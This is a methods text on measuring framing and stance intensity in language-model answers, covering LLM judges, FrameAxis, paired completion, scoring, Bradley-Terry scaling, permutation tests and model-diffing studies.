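Two answers can also divide their space in the same way but speak to the reader differently. Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, measured this with a framework called FRANZ. They collected 376,000 questions from Reddit communities concerned with seven countries and put them to three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. LLM judges then labelled the resulting 1.1 million or so answers for four features:

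- whether the answer speaks as a member of the community or as an outsider
- whether it uses human-like cues, such as empathy or claims to have emotions
- whether it generalises about a group of people
- whether it follows the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which ask a speaker to be truthful, relevant, clear and no more or less informative than necessary

Most answers took an outsider's position and avoided both generalisations and human-like cues. Ministral wrote as an insider about 11 percentage points more often than the other two models, and it also generalised more than they did in most of the countries and subjects tested. An answer about the driving charge that began "We all know what our streets are like" would take an insider's position, while one that began "Residents of the city report" would take an outsider's, even if the rest was identical.

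Human checks give uneven support to these results. Two annotators examined 150 answers for each feature and decided whether the judge's labels were correct.

| Label checked | First annotator accepted | Second annotator accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 99% | 96% |
| Insider | 75% | 100% |
| No generalisation | 100% | 98% |
| Generalisation | 71% | 71% |
| Informativeness | 71% | 82% |
| Clarity | 71% | 84% |
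| Relevance | 51% | 73% |

The judges were more accurate when a feature was absent than when they reported finding it. This matters because the features are uncommon. If a judge found generalisations in 15% of a model's answers, and its error rates matched those in the table, the true figure would be about 11% or 12%. The annotators also saw the judge's label before deciding, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

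The relevance scores are weak evidence. Pawar and colleagues describe their results for the maxims as coarser than their other results, and note that the maxims reflect Western ideas of good conversation.

Pawar and colleagues' main finding about how the features combine is that insider answers are more likely to show empathy, validation and emotion. Some of this link may come from the judging, because Llama 3.1 8B judged both the insider label and the human-like cues and could count a sentence such as "I understand how frustrating that is" as evidence for both. They acknowledge this and say that settling it would require rescoring the answers with a judge from another model family. On a test set, Gemma's labels matched Llama's 73% of the time.

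### How automatic frame coding fails

An LLM judge can assign the wrong frame and support it with evidence that does not exist. Gupta, Saxena and colleagues (*Listening Between the Lines*, 2025) used Llama 3 8B to assign passages from podcast transcripts to one of six frames and list the key phrases behind each choice. An expert reviewed 600 labels, 100 for each frame. Accuracy was 76% for the social frame and 72% for the moral frame, but 41% for health and 32% for legal.

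One passage was about the benefits of growing 25 neglected crops. The model labelled its frame as legal and gave the key phrases "law", "regulation" and "court", none of which were in the passage. The prompt described the legal frame in terms of laws, regulations and court decisions, so the model probably took the phrases from it. In other cases the model returned "phrase1" and "phrase2", the placeholders that showed how to format the reply.

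A text search can catch these errors. The researcher tells the judge to copy the supporting words exactly, then rejects any label whose quoted words do not appear in the answer. The match should be strict. In one transcript, a speaker says "I don't look forward to" something, and the model's key phrase was "looking forward". A search that allowed different word endings would have accepted this phrase, even though it reverses the speaker's meaning.

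A model can also choose the wrong frame and support it with real quotations. When a speaker described the pleasure of flying a wartime training aircraft, the model chose the security frame and cited "aircraft" and "war birds", which are both in the passage, but the passage isn't about security. The same could happen with the driving charge if a sentence called parks the lungs of the city and a judge cited "lungs" as evidence of a health frame. Only reading the passage would reveal the mistake.

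Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, and current models would probably invent fewer phrases, but the texts would still be ambiguous. Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez (2026), in *Framing Migration News with LLMs*, used the same model to code news articles on migration with the 14 policy frames. It chose the same primary frame as the original human coders for 36% of articles when every frame was equally common, and for 42% when frames appeared in their natural proportions. The second figure is higher mainly because a few frames are very common. Some of the errors were understandable, such as labelling 17 of the 50 articles on policy as political.

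Ten people also coded ten of the articles, and as a group they chose three to six different frames for each article. They then read the model's explanation of its own choice and rated how much sense it made, giving an average of 4.1 out of 5 even though many had chosen a different frame. On one article, those who had disagreed with the model rated their willingness to switch to its frame at 4.33 out of 5. A convincing explanation is therefore poor evidence that a frame label is right. Human coders should record their own choice before they see the model's, as Alonso del Barrio and colleagues required.

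## Scoring how strongly an answer takes its side

Answers A and B both support the driving charge, but most readers would say Answer A supports it more strongly. They could mean at least three things by that. Researchers tend to call all of them intensity, although an answer can score high on one and low on another.

- **Extremity** is how far the position itself goes. Banning private cars from the centre is more extreme than charging them, and an all-day charge is more extreme than a rush-hour one.
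- **Share of assertion** is how much of the text states the answer's own view, as opposed to giving facts or reporting what others think.
- **Strength of wording** is how forcefully and confidently the answer puts its view. "Must" is stronger than "should", and "I tend to think" weakens whatever follows it.

An answer can take an extreme position tentatively, as in "Perhaps the city should ban private cars altogether", or a modest position firmly, as in "The city must try the charge for six months". If either sentence were the whole answer, that answer would consist entirely of assertion.

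When the question names a fixed proposal, answers that support it can't differ much in extremity. Answer A says the charge should "start now", but both answers support the same charge. If the question is open, a researcher can rank the possible recommendations by extremity, from a short trial to a complete ban, and record where each answer falls. The other two quantities take more work to measure.

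### Counting the sentences that state a view

Liu and Ren offer two ways to measure how much an answer speaks for itself. The cheaper one, the attribution rate, counts phrases from two fixed lists. One list has phrases such as "I think" and "in my view", and the other has phrases such as "research shows" and "experts argue":

attribution rate = own-view phrases / (own-view phrases + phrases crediting others)

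Answer B contains "I think" and three reports of what others expect or say. If the list covers all three reports, the rate is 1/4. A list of stock phrases could easily miss "Delivery firms say" and the other two, and the rate would then be 1. Answer A is the more assertive of the two, but it has no phrase of either kind, so its rate is 0/0, which is undefined. Liu and Ren leave such answers out.

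Their other measure, stance content density, uses whole sentences:

density = own-view sentences / (own-view sentences + sentences that state facts or report others' views)

Liu and Ren write this as B/(A + B), where A and B are types of sentence, not Answers A and B. Two LLM judges from different companies label every sentence. If they disagree, the sentence counts as filler and drops out of the formula.

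Answer A has four own-view sentences and one factual one, so its density is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Answer B as quoted has one own-view sentence and three reports, so its density is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. The earlier count of two own-view sentences would fit if Answer B ended by repeating its verdict, for example with "The charge is worth introducing," which would raise its density to 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4. One sentence changes the density of such short texts considerably, so researchers should average it over many answers.

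Attribution rate and density can differ. Liu and Ren put 104 questions to eight models in five wordings. With neutral wording, most models had an attribution rate near zero but a density of 0.27 to 0.48, so they were stating views without phrases like "I think". The use of these phrases can also change when the expressed stance barely does. When the question asked for the model's own position instead of expert opinion, Gemini 3.1 Pro's attribution rate rose by 0.47 and its density by only 0.09.

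Still, the two increases correlated at 0.95 across the eight models, so the phrase lists ranked the models in much the same order as the sentence labels did. The lists may be good enough for a rough ranking, but not for deciding whether a particular answer takes a side.

Density also depends heavily on how the researcher asks. Asking a model to map out the range of opinions reduced density almost to zero, as did asking for expert opinion. Telling the model that the answer was "fairly clear-cut" and inviting it to disagree raised density nearly as much as asking for the model's own view did, and for several models it raised density more.

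The phrase lists take almost no compute to run, while the sentence labels took 1,040 judge calls for each model's 520 answers. Liu and Ren did not check the judges against human labels or record how often the judges disagreed, so the accuracy of the labels is unknown.

Even with perfect labels, density would not measure how strongly a sentence is worded or which side it supports. "I would lean towards the charge" and "the charge is a moral necessity" each count as one own-view sentence. If Answer B added an own-view sentence conceding that the charge would be hard on poorer drivers, its density would go up although its support had become more qualified. A researcher interested in support should also record whether each own-view sentence favours the charge.

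### How strongly a text uses a frame

Intensity can also mean how heavily an answer relies on a frame, such as fairness, regardless of how firmly it supports the charge. *FrameAxis* (Kwak, An and colleagues, 2020) measures this with pairs of opposite adjectives such as "fair" and "unfair". It uses 1,621 pairs from a dictionary database, and a researcher can substitute others.

The method uses embeddings of single words. Subtracting the embedding of "unfair" from that of "fair" gives an axis. Every word in the text then gets a value *c*, its cosine similarity to the axis, which is positive if the word leans towards "fair", negative if it leans towards "unfair" and near zero if it does neither. If *n* is the number of times each word occurs, the two scores are:

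bias = Σ n·c / Σ n

intensity = Σ n·(c − b)² / Σ n

Here *b* is the bias of the whole collection of texts. Bias measures which end of the axis the words are closer to on average, while intensity measures how far they lie from *b* in either direction.

An invented four-word text has two words with a value of 0.4 and two with a value of 0, and *b* is 0. Its bias is 0.8/4 = 0.2 and its intensity is 0.32/4 = 0.08. If one of the 0.4s becomes −0.4, the bias falls to 0 but the intensity stays at 0.08, because the text has as much language about fairness as before, now split between both ends of the scale.

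To see whether a score is unusual, Kwak and colleagues compare it with scores from 1,000 random samples of the same size. They also remove words that name the topic, because these may not be neutral. In the embeddings they used, "food" is much closer to "savory" (0.43) than to "unsavory" (0.16), so keeping it would push the score of every restaurant review slightly towards "savory". For answers about the driving charge, the researcher should check whether "charge" and "drivers" also lean towards one side.

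In the journal version of the paper, Kwak and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers which of two sets of word pairs better described a group of restaurant reviews. One set contained the method's top ten pairs, and the other contained ten random pairs. The workers chose the method's set 87.5% of the time for bias and 75% for intensity, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This is an easy test, and restaurant reviews are an easy subject because most are plainly positive or negative.

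The scores don't measure stance. Answer A says it is "unfair" that residents without cars must live with drivers' noise, but an opponent might say that the charge is unfair to commuters, and both sentences would lean towards "unfair". In the paper's analysis of 50,073 news headlines, conservative outlets used the illegal–legal axis more intensively in immigration news and leaned more towards "illegal", but the headline closest to "legal" came from the conservative *National Review*, which was defending Donald Trump's immigration order as legal.

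FrameAxis needs no labelled examples or calls to a language model for its basic scores, so researchers can use it to look for differences between large sets of answers with little labour or computing. Kwak and colleagues say that it can't replace close reading.

### Paired completion

Angus and O'Neill (2024), in *Paired Completion*, start from example sentences instead of single words. The researcher writes five to ten sentences for each of two frames. The software puts one or two sentences from one frame in front of the text, and a language model calculates how probable the text would be as a continuation. It then does the same with sentences from the other frame. The score is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

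Δ = lp(x | s₁) − lp(x | s₂)

Here *x* is the text, *s₁* and *s₂* are the example sentences, and lp(x | s) is the log probability of *x* after *s*. A positive score means the text fits the first frame better. Subtracting also removes the effect of how common the text is in itself.

Suppose the sentence about delivery firms in Answer B has a log-probability of −38 after "Fewer cars would make the city work better" and −41 after "Drivers already pay enough". The difference is 3, so the sentence is e³, or about 20, times as probable after the supportive example. (These figures are invented.)

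Angus and O'Neill tested whether the method picks the right frame, but not whether a higher score means that readers find the framing stronger. The score is a difference between log-probabilities added up over all the words, so a long answer can score higher than a short one with equally strong wording. Dividing by the number of words would help, but someone would still have to check the result against readers' judgements.

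The table shows how well several methods sorted artificial sentences about climate change, domestic violence and misogyny, and the cost of the model calls at 2024 prices. F1 measures accuracy and reaches 1 when there are no errors.

| Method | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Paired completion, Llama 2 70B, two examples | 0.896 | $0.45 |
| Paired completion, Mixtral, two examples | 0.898 | $0.28 |
| Asking GPT-4 Turbo which frame fits | 0.932–0.933 | $1.84–2.60 |
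| Asking GPT-3.5 Turbo which frame fits | 0.879–0.883 | $0.09–0.13 |
| Classifier trained on embeddings of 500 labelled texts | 0.930 | $0.002, plus labelling |

Angus and O'Neill's claim that paired completion is much cheaper than asking a model directly holds for GPT-4 Turbo, but asking GPT-3.5 Turbo cost even less than paired completion and was nearly as accurate. With current prices and models, needing so few examples is a stronger reason to use paired completion than its cost.

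The method works badly when the frames are not opposed. On tweets about immigration, F1 ranged from 0.09 to 0.87 across 55 pairs of frames, though some frames had very few tweets. The method did worst at separating immigrants as victims of global poverty from immigrants as people suffering hardship, which even a careful human reader might struggle to tell apart. It would therefore be better suited to comparing support for the charge with opposition than to comparing health with economics, since a supporter can easily mention both.

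The model also has to report probabilities for text that the researcher supplies. When Angus and O'Neill wrote, OpenAI offered this only for its older completion models. Open-weight models running on the researcher's own machine can do it.

### Similar embeddings can hide opposite claims

Embedding the answers and treating those close together as agreeing would be simpler but risky, because embeddings often put opposite claims close together. Kleiman, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ArguAgent*, ran into this problem while building a classroom tool that groups students with different views for discussion. They first tried to sort students' positions by embedding similarity, but "Objects DO change shape" and "Objects DON'T change shape" came out as highly similar because both are about objects changing shape, so they switched to a language model. They give no similarity figures, and researchers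 rather than students wrote the 200 answers, but the failure is easy to reproduce.

In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about research grants differed by only two words and had a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

Telling the embedding model which side to look for doesn't reliably help. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, gave models a claim and an instruction to find arguments supporting or attacking it. The best of the three models they tested returned arguments on the right topic but the wrong side 39.7% of the time. Further training on examples cut this to 2%. But on another set of arguments, the same training raised the share on the right side but the wrong topic from 5.6% to 12.9%.

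Embeddings contain information about stance. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) shows that people on online deliberation platforms were more likely to approve of statements whose embeddings were closer to those of their own statements. The classifier in the table above also reached an F1 of 0.930 using only embeddings. However, similarity between embeddings mixes stance with topic, wording and style, and topic usually dominates. A classifier can learn from labelled examples which part of the embedding reflects stance.

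The same weakness affects any score based on distance from example texts, including the one Bang and colleagues used for headlines. Before relying on such a score, a researcher can reverse the position in a dozen answers and check whether each score changes sign.

### Asking a language model for a score

Strength of wording is the hardest of the three quantities to count. Word lists that give each word a positive or negative value measure tone rather than strength. They would make Answer A look negative because it uses words such as "pollutant", "damaged" and "unfair", even though it argues for the charge.

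Griswold and colleagues compared word lists with language models for measuring stance in tweets about Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Two people scored each tweet's stance on the candidate from −1 to 1, with high agreement (0.85). GPT-4o's scores correlated with theirs at 0.783 without special training. VADER, a popular word list, showed no clear relationship with the human scores for stance on Biden in tweets that mentioned both men. Training GPT-4o on human scores improved its performance further.

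Language models' scores tend to cluster around a few values. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate political texts from 1 to 9. Llama 3.3 70B gave most campaign adverts either a 1 or an 8 for negativity, while scores based on human comparisons were spread along a continuous scale. Two answers that clearly differ in strength can therefore easily get the same score from a model.

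One remedy uses the probabilities behind the model's choice. Before it writes a score, the model assigns a probability to every possible score, and the researcher can take the average:

score = Σ k·P(k) / Σ P(k)

Here *k* runs from 1 to 9 and P(k) is the probability of that score. Suppose a judge rates the wording of two answers. For the first, it gives 6 a probability of 0.1, 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.3, so the average is 7.2. For the second, the probabilities of the same scores are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, so the average is 6.7. Direct scoring would give both answers a 7.

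Another remedy is to show the judge two texts and ask which is stronger. A third is to fine-tune (further train) a smaller model on pairs that people have already compared.

Licht and colleagues tested these methods on survey answers expressing fear of immigration, on campaign adverts, and on statements by members of Congress that varied in how much they were "grandstanding". They based the correct order on tens of thousands of human comparisons. Each cell in the table gives the rank correlation with that order, where 1 is perfect, followed by the typical error on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompted model was Qwen 2.5 72B, with five examples in the prompt.

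| Method | Fear of immigration | Negative adverts | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison, Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.84, error 0.16 | 0.87, error 0.19 | 0.56, error 0.19 |
| Probability-weighted scores, Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.87, error 0.20 | 0.92, error 0.17 | 0.66, error 0.29 |
| DeBERTa fine-tuned on 2,000 pairs | 0.89, error 0.19 | 0.89, error 0.19 | 0.73, error 0.22 |

Pairwise comparison beat plain direct scoring, but weighted scores ranked the texts better than pairwise comparison did on all three datasets. People, by contrast, are usually better at comparing than at rating.

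On two of the three datasets, pairwise comparison had a smaller error than weighted scoring, even though its ranking was worse. Weighted scores are therefore the better choice for ranking answers, but researchers who want to measure how far apart the answers are should also check the errors. Weighting also makes little difference when a model puts nearly all the probability on one score each time. Llama 3.3 70B ranked the adverts almost as well as Qwen did, at 0.90, but its error was 0.25 because its scores were still bunched together.

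DeBERTa is far smaller than Qwen, but about 500 labelled pairs were enough for it to match the best prompted model on grandstanding. It needed more pairs for the other two datasets. For a few hundred answers about one driving charge, labelling 500 pairs would be more work than comparing the answers by hand.

Companies that sell access to closed models often reveal few probabilities or none. GPT-4o returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely options, so for most texts at least one of the nine scores was missing. The missing scores must have had low probabilities, which may be why GPT-4o still did about as well as the open models on the adverts.

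The judge's instructions matter as much as the scoring method. For the survey answers, Licht and colleagues told the judge to rate only fear, anxiety or worry, and to ignore whether the writer disliked or blamed immigrants. A judge of the driving-charge answers should likewise be told to rate how forcefully the answer is worded, and to ignore how many reasons it gives and how far its proposal goes. Otherwise a single score will combine all three kinds of intensity.

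### Turning comparisons into a scale

Pairwise comparisons produce wins and losses, which the researcher still has to convert into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each text a strength λ and assumes that the chance of A winning against B is:

P(A beats B) = e^λ(A) / (e^λ(A) + e^λ(B))

The chance of B winning has the same denominator, with e^λ(B) on top. Dividing one by the other leaves the odds:

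P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) = e^(λ(A) − λ(B))

Taking logarithms gives the gap between the two strengths:

λ(A) − λ(B) = ln [P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)]

Suppose 20 people compare Answers A and B, and 15 of them find A more strongly worded. The best estimate of A's chance of winning a comparison is 15/20, or 0.75. The odds are 0.75/0.25 = 3, so the gap between their scores is ln 3, or about 1.10. Only the gap is meaningful, so the researcher can set B to 0 and A to 1.10, or centre the scale and set A to 0.55 and B to −0.55.

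With only 20 comparisons, the estimate is rough. The standard error is √(1/15 + 1/5), or 0.52, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 2.11. If all 20 people had chosen A, the odds would be 20 to 0 and the estimated gap would be infinite. Software avoids this by pulling extreme estimates towards zero.

The model can also estimate the gap between two answers that nobody has compared directly. If B beats a third answer, C, with odds of 2 to 1, the gap between them is ln 2. Adding this to the gap of ln 3 between A and B puts A above C by ln 3 + ln 2 = ln 6, which predicts that A would beat C six times out of seven.

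A gap of 1.10 means that judges pick A three times as often as B, not that A is three times as forceful. If two answers were identical except that one used "should" and the other "really should", every judge might choose the second, and the gap would be huge although the difference in force is slight. The scale measures how reliably judges can tell texts apart, which often but not always corresponds to the size of the difference.

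An LLM judge's choice can also depend on which text comes first and how each text is labeled. Licht and colleagues therefore present each pair in four arrangements, swapping the order and the labels "1" and "2", and average the results. In one of their examples, the judge's preference for the same text ranged from 0.30 to 0.996 across the four arrangements, with an average of 0.69. Used alone, the arrangement that gave 0.996 would have made a fairly close comparison look almost certain. Running one judge 20 times on the same pair also isn't the same as asking 20 people, since the judge will tend to repeat its own mistakes.

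The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the number of answers. A hundred answers need 100 direct scores but form 4,950 pairs, which take 19,800 judge calls if each pair is judged in all four arrangements. Comparing each answer with 20 others reduces this to 1,000 pairs and 4,000 calls. The texts in Licht and colleagues' datasets had about 20 to 38 comparisons each.

### Choosing a method

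| What the researcher wants to know | Method | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How far the recommendation goes | Ordered list of possible recommendations | An open question and a clear coding rule |
| How much of the answer states its own view | Stance content density | Sentence labels from two judges, checked by a person |
| Which end of a word pair a set of answers leans towards | FrameAxis | Word embeddings and plenty of text |
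| Which of two opposed frames a text fits | Paired completion | Five to ten examples per frame and a model that reports probabilities for supplied text |
| How forceful the wording is, across many answers | Probability-weighted scores | A few scored examples and access to the score probabilities |
| The same, without access to probabilities | Pairwise comparison with Bradley-Terry | Many judge calls, in swapped order |
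| The same, for many thousands of answers | Fine-tuned small model | About 500 to 2,000 labelled pairs |

For answers that take no side, seven-point ratings of slant are more suitable than any of these.

A study of the driving charge with 50 supporting answers from each model could sensibly combine stance content density with pairwise comparison. Density would show how much of each answer is argument in its own voice, and the comparisons would show how forceful that argument is. With only a hundred answers, people could do a good share of the comparisons themselves.

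The researcher should report the two results separately. Liu and Ren combined density with their other measures into one score, and the top-ranked model depended on the weights. Their published formula ranked DeepSeek V3.2 first, while density alone ranked Gemma 3 27B first. A reader who saw only the combined score could not tell whether a model scored high for stating more views of its own or for using "I think" more often.

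## Testing whether two sets of answers differ

Answers A and B have only one of their five reasons in common, but this could happen even if the two models treat the driving charge the same way. If the researcher asked the first model again, it might leave out child health and mention buses instead, and its two answers might have as little in common as A and B do. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* that each answer is one draw from the many that a model could have written, so two single answers can differ by chance alone. The collection therefore includes repeated answers, so that the researcher can check whether the two models' answers differ more from each other than each model's answers differ among themselves.

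### The excess distance

The calculation starts with a distance between two answers. For stated reasons, this can be 1 minus the Jaccard overlap, which puts Answers A and B at 0.8. The researcher then averages the distance over every pair with one answer from each model ("between"), and over every pair of answers from the same model ("within"):

excess distance = between − (within A + within B) / 2

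Suppose two models answer 40 questions about city policy five times each, and both support the proposal every time. The researcher calculates the distances between answers separately for each question, then averages them across questions. The average distance is 0.40 between the models, 0.30 within Model A and 0.34 within Model B. The two within-model figures average 0.32, so the excess is 0.40 − 0.32 = 0.08, and most of the distance between the models is variation that also occurs within each model. Answers A and B, at 0.8, were an unusually distant pair. If the two models had the same distribution of answers, the excess would be close to zero and could fall slightly below it by chance.

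Subtracting only one model's within-model distance would give 0.10 or 0.06, depending on the model chosen. Some published measures don't subtract within-model distance at all. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) defines semantic distance as 1 minus the average similarity between two models' answers, so a model with varied answers would have a nonzero distance from itself.

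*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) uses the energy distance, which is twice the excess, or 0.16 here. Its code includes each answer's zero distance from itself in the within-model averages. With 40 answers to a prompt, as in that code, these zeros barely change the averages. With five, they would cut the within-model averages by a fifth and raise the excess from 0.08 to 0.144, so a small study should leave them out.

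The result also depends on which distance the researcher chooses. One participant in *Beyond One Output* (2026) noticed that a model's stories had many different plots but were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and asked, "Is that similar?" Statistics can't determine whether such stories count as similar. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that, across six types of question, different models' answers were close in meaning but shared little wording, so the choice between word overlap and embeddings matters here too.

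### A permutation test

An excess of 0.08 could still be luck. A permutation test estimates how often luck would produce an excess that large if the models' names made no difference:

1. Calculate the actual excess, averaged over the 40 questions.
2. For each question, pool the ten answers and randomly assign five to "Model A" and five to "Model B".
3. Recalculate the average excess with these shuffled names.
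4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often the shuffled excess is at least as large as the actual one.

The p-value is then:

p = (1 + count) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If 4 of 999 shuffles reach 0.08, p is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. *Open CDLM* (2026) notes that the smallest possible p-value is 1/(number of shuffles + 1), so 99 shuffles cannot give one below 0.01.

The names should be shuffled only among answers to the same question. Otherwise, a shuffled group for the driving charge could include answers about a tram line, and the distances would mostly reflect the change of subject. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) builds in this restriction by setting the similarity between answers to different prompts to zero. Rauba and colleagues say researchers should shuffle the answers, not the distances, because each answer contributes to many distances.

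Three answers from each model are too few to test whether the models differ on a single question. There are only 20 ways to assign six answers to two models, three to each, and swapping the models' names leaves the excess unchanged, so p can't fall below 2/20, or 0.1.

A small p-value may also reflect a quirk of wording. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) proposes a broader null hypothesis that includes differences no larger than those caused by irrelevant rewordings. In the invented study, the researcher could put each question to Model A in a second wording. If its answers to the two wordings differed by 0.39 on average, the 0.40 difference between the models would barely exceed the effect of rewording.

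### Why questions are the independent units

The permutation test shows whether the models differ on these 40 questions. How confidently we can extend that result to other questions depends mainly on how many questions the study has, because five answers to the same question tend to be similar.

Suppose Model A mentions health in all five answers to 12 of the questions and in none of its answers to the other 28. That is 60 answers out of 200, or 30%. Treating the 200 answers as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points. But the repeats add no information about which questions prompt the model to mention health, so the effective sample size is 40 and the margin is about 14 points.

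*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes the noise that arises when a model answers the same question again from the noise caused by the choice of questions. Repeating each question more times reduces only the first kind. Comparing models question by question can greatly reduce the second, and the paper reports that this can reveal differences several times smaller than would otherwise be detectable.

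Answers to rewordings of the same question aren't independent. *Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of whether models refer users to professional help, rephrased each item from two symptom questionnaires five times, averaged the results for each of 42 symptoms, and ran its tests on the 42 averages. This is cautious, since it treats all prompts about a symptom as perfectly correlated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust for how similar the results within a group actually are. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) shows that intervals based on the central limit theorem, the usual source of margins of error, can be unreliable in small studies, even with clustered standard errors.

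A sign-flip test can be used for a difference that can go either way, such as how much more often Model A mentions health than Model B, and it treats each question as one unit. The researcher calculates the difference for every question, repeatedly reverses the signs of a random selection, and checks how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the real one. *Does a Large Language Model Really Speak in Human-Like Language?* (2025) sets out the procedure, but its printed p-value formula mistakenly counts the randomized results that fall short of the real result instead of those that match or exceed it.

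In the earlier example, both models supported only five of the ten proposals, which is too few for this test to establish much. Five differences have 32 possible patterns of signs, and at least two of them are as extreme as the observed pattern, so p can't go below 2/32, or about 0.06, however much the models differ. With six questions, the minimum would be 2/64, or about 0.03.

The excess distance needs a different method because its random variation is not symmetric. The researcher can resample the 40 questions with replacement a thousand times and report the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. *Language Model Maps* also resamples prompts to estimate uncertainty.

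### Testing many measures at once

A researcher who tests 20 independent measures at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive if the models don't differ on any of them. The simplest protection is to choose one main measure before looking at the answers.

When a researcher tests several measures, the Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. With 20 measures, each needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less, which takes at least 399 shuffles. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, here to 5%. The researcher sorts the p-values for all *m* measures from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/*m*, the second with 2 × 0.05/*m* and so on, and keeps every result up to and including the last one that passes.

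| Measure (invented results) | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of reasons | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| Share of words on health | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| Strength of wording | 0.028 | 0.03 |
| Stance content density | 0.035 | 0.04 |
| Share of words on fairness | 0.300 | 0.05 |

Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the first four measures. Bonferroni would keep only the overlap of reasons, because its threshold is 0.01 for all five. Bonferroni is stricter, so it suits a claim that rests on a single measure. Benjamini–Hochberg is more suitable when looking for differences to investigate further.

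### Finding differences nobody listed

All of these tests need a measure that somebody has already thought of. Comparing word frequencies can reveal unexpected words, but the researcher still has to interpret them. A language model can instead read samples from both sets and propose descriptions of how they differ, such as "mentions children more often". A second step then tests each description on answers the model hasn't seen.

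Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) introduced this approach in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*. They gave GPT-3 five texts from each group and had it complete a sentence about how the groups differed. They repeated this with different samples to get 60 descriptions, and a second model checked each description on 400 random pairs of texts and ranked the descriptions. The researchers tested the method on 54 pairs of groups whose differences people had already described. A mid-sized GPT-3 without the checking step or extra training produced a description close to the human one for 7% of pairs. With both, it reached 61%, and the largest GPT-3 reached 76%. A pair counted as a success if any of the top five descriptions was close. All the pairs were known to differ, so the results don't show how often the method would report a difference between groups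 that don't differ.

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to pairs of models answering the same prompts. GPT-4o proposes scales such as "formal to friendly", and two LLM judges decide which answer in each pair is further along the scale. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, and a preference that changes with the order counts as a tie. The system discards scales on which the judges rarely agree or the models barely differ. On chatbot conversations, using the remaining scales, the system could tell which answer came from Llama 3 70B and which from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A generic list of ten scales reached 72%, so the discovered scales were a modest improvement.

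Dunlap and colleagues' mathematics test comes close to a same-verdict comparison because it used only questions that both GPT-4o and Llama 405B had answered correctly. The scales identified the model 97% of the time. But the main differences were step headings, length and notation, so this accuracy is weak evidence that the models reasoned differently. They also warn that running the system again can produce different scales.

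Other methods use a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that converts an embedding, or a model's internal state as it processes a text, into a long list of features. Only a few features are active for any given text, and many correspond to an idea, such as surprise. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) select the features that best predict an outcome, then have a language model describe each one. On headlines, restaurant reviews and congressional speeches, 45 of their 60 descriptions remained significant on held-out texts after a Bonferroni correction, compared with at most 24 for three other methods. For the speeches, an older word-based analysis had linked the phrase "oil companies" to Democrats. The new method found that Democrats criticise oil companies, which is closer to a frame.

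*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied such features to models' answers and found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in a question about 20 percentage points more often than nine other models did. The method cost between an eighth and a half as much as having a language model propose the differences. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that these tools are best for finding unlisted concepts and that simpler methods often work as well for known ones. The researcher may as well directly count a reason that is already on the coding list, such as child health.

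*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared the language-model method with the autoencoder method and found them about equally accurate on 500 held-out prompts. The language-model method gave broader descriptions. For example, it reported that one version of Gemini "uses tables", while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. Neither method detected that one model had been trained to assume its user was female, because the assumption almost never showed up in answers to ordinary prompts.

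Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) add the strictest testing in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They group related prompts and collect a model's answers before and after a change. A language model then reads about 20 pairs of answers from each group and proposes one difference between them. A judge that doesn't know which model wrote an answer scores how well the answer fits that description. All answers to a prompt go either to the proposing step or to the test, so near-identical answers can't appear in both. They apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to the results.

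In every run, the method recovered a personality that had been planted in a model through its instructions. It was then tested on three real changes, including retraining a model on another model's reasoning and training a model to forget Harry Potter. On 135 groups of prompts about personality and values, an average of 108 descriptions passed for the first of these models and none passed for the second. The second result suggests that the method doesn't readily report false differences. But on prompts about people and other named entities, 10 of 50 descriptions passed for the second model, so we can't conclude that it was otherwise unchanged.

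The remaining change edited a model's factual knowledge and barely affected its yes-or-no answers to the personality prompts. But for its free-form answers, 41 of the 135 descriptions passed, including one of a tendency to drift into politics in Belarus and Albania.

A description can pass without being true in every detail. Descriptions often combine several differences, and Pope and colleagues say that a pass shows only that the description as a whole helps to tell the models apart. For example, "Model A is more personal and talks more about children" could pass just because Model A is more personal. The researcher should split such a description in two and test each half on new questions.

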